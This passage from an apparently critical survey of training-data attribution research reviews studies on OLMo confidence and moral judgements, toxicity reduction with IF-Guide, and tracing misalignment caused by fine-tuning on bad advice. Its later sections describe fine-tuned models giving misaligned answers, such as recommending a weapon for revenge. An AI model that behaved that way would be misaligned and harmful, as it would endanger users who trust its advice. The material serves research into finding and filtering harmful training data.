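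This is much better evidence than a plausible-looking list, because the researchers changed the pretraining data of the same models whose behaviour they had traced. But the largest drops generally occurred for patterns the models had barely learned, such as one on which the full models scored 31%, where guessing would score 50%. The rules for discarding direct evidence also let some through. For agreement between "this" or "those" and a noun, the rules covered only nouns on a fixed list, so a sentence with "those products" counted as indirect. Dai and colleagues did not check a sample by hand, so some of the measured effect could come from sentences that contain the pattern.

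### Stated confidence and moral judgements in OLMo models

When a model says there is a 90% chance that its answer is right, the number might reflect what it learned about the subject or just the way people talk about certainty. Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, developed TracVC to distinguish the two. For each of 4,817 questions, it uses BM25 to retrieve ten documents that share words with the question and the model's answer, and ten that share words with the request for a probability and the number given. It does this separately for pretraining and post-training data. It then scores each document by comparing its gradient with the gradient of the whole exchange, using only the input embeddings.

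TracVC compares every content document with every confidence document for the same question. It divides the number of comparisons in which the content document has more influence by the number in which the confidence document does, so a ratio above 1 means that content more often has the greater influence. The table gives the ratios for three chat models, with the share of comparisons that each overall ratio implies.

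| Model | Pretraining data | Post-training data | Both | Comparisons won by content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 44% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.12 | 1.72 | 1.42 | 59% |
| OLMo 7B | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.16 | 54% |

Xia and colleagues suggest that OLMo 2 13B may imitate expressions of certainty without basing them on what it knows. The differences are modest. A more basic problem is that the model's overall ratio barely changed, from 0.78 to 0.75, when they left the stated probability out of the calculation. They take this as a sign that the method is robust, but the stated probability is what the method is supposed to explain. A score that hardly depends on it may mostly reflect the question and the wording of the request.

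Another weakness of the pretraining figures for the OLMo 2 models is that Xia and colleagues retrieved documents from an index of Dolma 1.7, an earlier corpus than the mix on which OLMo 2 trained. The models may never have trained on some of those documents. The indexes that Xia and colleagues built of the post-training data do match what the models trained on, and they show the same ordering. No one changed the data to test the result, though this would be feasible for post-training, where the datasets are public and small enough that the models could be retrained without the examples that mention confidence.

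*One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used OLMoTrace to look for the origins of moral judgements. The study gave 13 models moral dilemmas in six languages and traced the answers of one, OLMo 2 32B. Across 26,382 English answers, only about 3.1% of tokens matched the training data word for word, and the figure was nearly the same for right and wrong judgements. More than 90% of the matching documents came from the web corpus DCLM. Farid and colleagues conclude that the model abstracts from varied text instead of reproducing memorised judgements.

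The conclusion may well be true, but the 3.1% is weak evidence for it. In Liu and colleagues' infini-gram experiments, even newly written human text contained many six-token runs that occur in a large corpus, so the figure is probably low in large part because OLMoTrace favours rare spans. The share from DCLM means little without a base rate, since DCLM supplies most of OLMo 2's pretraining text.

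Post-training data supplied 2.8% of the matching documents for English answers, although it makes up only about 0.035% of the tokens in OLMoTrace's index (1.6 billion of 4.6 trillion). Its share of the documents is about 80 times its share of the tokens, although the two measures are not quite comparable. Much of the wording in the model's moral explanations seems to come from the examples that trained it to be a chatbot, as Farid and colleagues suspect for some other languages.

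They also report that about 97% of the matching web pages for English answers were in English, and that answers in other languages mostly matched pages in the same language. An exact search misses translations, so it could hardly have found anything else. But influence can cross languages. Ruis and colleagues often found the answers to English factual questions in highly ranked Spanish or Portuguese documents. English text could therefore have shaped the Russian judgements without OLMoTrace being able to find a match. Farid and colleagues state that their matches do not show that any document produced a judgement, and they did no retraining.

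### Toxic language, by document and by token

Deletion has most clearly exposed a bad trace in the case of toxicity. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) trained a 160-million-parameter model with the Pythia design on a billion tokens of web text. The model's own toxic completions were too rare and too similar to serve as queries, so the researchers took toxic passages from a public benchmark, averaged the query gradients and ranked the training documents with EK-FAC. Deleting up to 10% of the documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Deleting half reduced it by 33% but considerably weakened the model's general ability.

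They identified two causes. Many top-ranked documents were full of ordinary tokens, such as punctuation and "the", which help to predict toxic and harmless text alike. A single score for a long document also hides one abusive sentence among thousands of harmless words. Their method, IF-Guide, therefore subtracts the average gradient of non-toxic passages and scores each token separately. It selects up to 2% of the corpus, taking high-scoring tokens and their immediate neighbours and starting with documents that have many high-scoring tokens.

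IF-Guide then keeps the selected tokens in the data and trains the model to avoid them:

loss = −(sum of log-probabilities of the other tokens) + (sum of log-probabilities of the selected tokens)

The table shows the results for the smallest model. Coalson and colleagues generated 25 completions per prompt and used a classifier to rate them from 0 to 1. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

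| Training | Average of the highest toxicity rating per prompt | Prompts with at least one toxic completion | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the data | 0.557 | 56.0% | 25.84 |
| Without documents containing banned words | 0.413 | 39.0% | 25.63 |
| Without documents the classifier rated toxic | 0.339 | 30.4% | 25.63 |
| IF-Guide | 0.101 | 5.4% | 26.77 |

IF-Guide reduced toxicity far more than any deletion did. It also roughly halved subtler toxicity, such as stereotyping, in a 1-billion-parameter model, as measured by a different classifier. Perplexity increased more in larger models, rising from 17.83 to 23.01 in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

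IF-Guide scored tokens instead of documents, but it also penalised the selected text instead of deleting it, so the improvement may not come from token scoring alone. Penalising toxic tokens should make a model less toxic even if it learned its toxicity from other text, so the penalty tests how useful the tokens are for detoxifying a model. Testing whether the trace found the cause means deleting the selected text, and on that test influence did worse than the simple classifier, which cut the toxicity rating by 39% without raising perplexity. The comparison somewhat favours the classifier, because the same classifier rated the completions. Matlin and colleagues also point out that the experiments don't show whether IF-Guide would beat a token classifier that needs little compute, once the compute used to calculate influence is counted.

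Scores from one model worked almost as well for training another, so the 160-million-parameter model could choose the tokens for a model several times its size. This cuts scoring time from 145 hours to 7.5. The transfer between models may also mean that the scores mostly pick out text that is toxic in general, which would make them less useful for studying any particular model.

### Harmful advice and queries defined by a concept

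Labels don't help when every training example shows the behaviour. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* describes fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on 5,900 examples of wrong or unsafe career advice. Another model then judged about 45% of the fine-tuned model's answers to a set of unrelated questions to be misaligned. To find out which examples mattered most, the researchers sampled ten answers to each of 44 questions and weighted each answer's gradient by the difference between its rating and the average for that question. Misaligned and acceptable answers get weights of opposite sign, so the effect of anything they share, such as being in English, cancels out.

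The researchers then removed 20% of the examples in several ways and retrained 12 times for each. WildGuard is a separate classifier that detects harmful text.

| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None, or a random 20% | about 45% |
| Most influential 20% | about 40% |
| Least influential 20% | almost 55% |
| 20% that WildGuard rated most harmful | about 45% |
| 20% that WildGuard rated least harmful | about 47% |

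The influence scores predicted the direction of the change both times, and WildGuard's ratings had little effect. In another experiment, the researchers mixed good and bad advice in equal parts. WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998 against 0.917 for EK-FAC, yet filtering by influence changed the model's behaviour at least as much as filtering by WildGuard's ratings. So a method that is worse at identifying labelled documents can still be at least as good at finding the documents that affect behaviour.

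Removing the most influential fifth of the examples left most of the misalignment in place. Training on a random 5% produced slightly more misalignment than training on all of them, so nearly any part of the dataset can teach the behaviour, and deleting a few bad documents would not prevent it. The scores worked best for the model that produced them, whereas the toxicity scores transferred well to other models.

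All of these queries consist of particular sentences, and their incidental content can distort the ranking. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, give the example of a model that was asked about getting revenge and recommended buying a weapon, with asides about identity verification and privacy. Standard influence functions traced this answer to training examples about legal terms, tax relief and cooking. The researchers wanted to know what had made the model malicious, so they replaced the output with a concept:

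activation of the concept = v · a(x)

Here a(x) is the model's internal state at one layer for the text x, and v is a direction that represents "evil". A simple classifier trained on internal states can provide such a direction. The gradient of this activation replaces the query gradient in the influence formula, and the rest stays the same. For the revenge answer, the highest new scores went to examples about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime, which came almost entirely from the malicious half of the data.

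Kowal and colleagues tested the rankings by filtering the fine-tuning data and retraining. They used four datasets, each half ordinary and half harmful, and the harmful examples included bad medical advice, insecure code and wrong solutions to mathematics problems. On every dataset, filtering by concept influence had a larger effect on how evil the retrained model was than filtering by standard influence functions did. Both methods are slow, so the researchers also derived shortcuts. Leaving out the curvature and the way parameters connect one text to another reduces the formula to a comparison between v and the model's internal states on the training example. The simplest shortcut, Vector Filter, scores an example as v · a(x) and needs no gradients.

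Vector Filter processed 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, compared with 1,170 seconds for concept influence. It also did best on a real dataset of chatbot conversations. Fine-tuning on the full dataset raised the evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100, while fine-tuning on the 5% of conversations that Vector Filter rated safest gave a score of 0.8 and equally good instruction-following. These scores are all close to zero, so the gain in safety is small in absolute terms. Vector Filter sometimes failed completely when the training data was far from the behaviour of interest, as with the mathematics mistakes. Wrong sums don't look evil, so a method that only examines the text cannot detect that training on them makes a model worse.

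The experiments cover fine-tuning sets of thousands of examples. At the measured speeds, and if documents were similar in length, scoring the 3.2 billion documents behind OLMo 2 32B on the same hardware would take about six years with Vector Filter and about 119 years with concept influence. Running the Vector Filter shortcut on many processors in parallel would make it feasible for an open pretraining corpus, but it is the version that misses harm in text that looks harmless.
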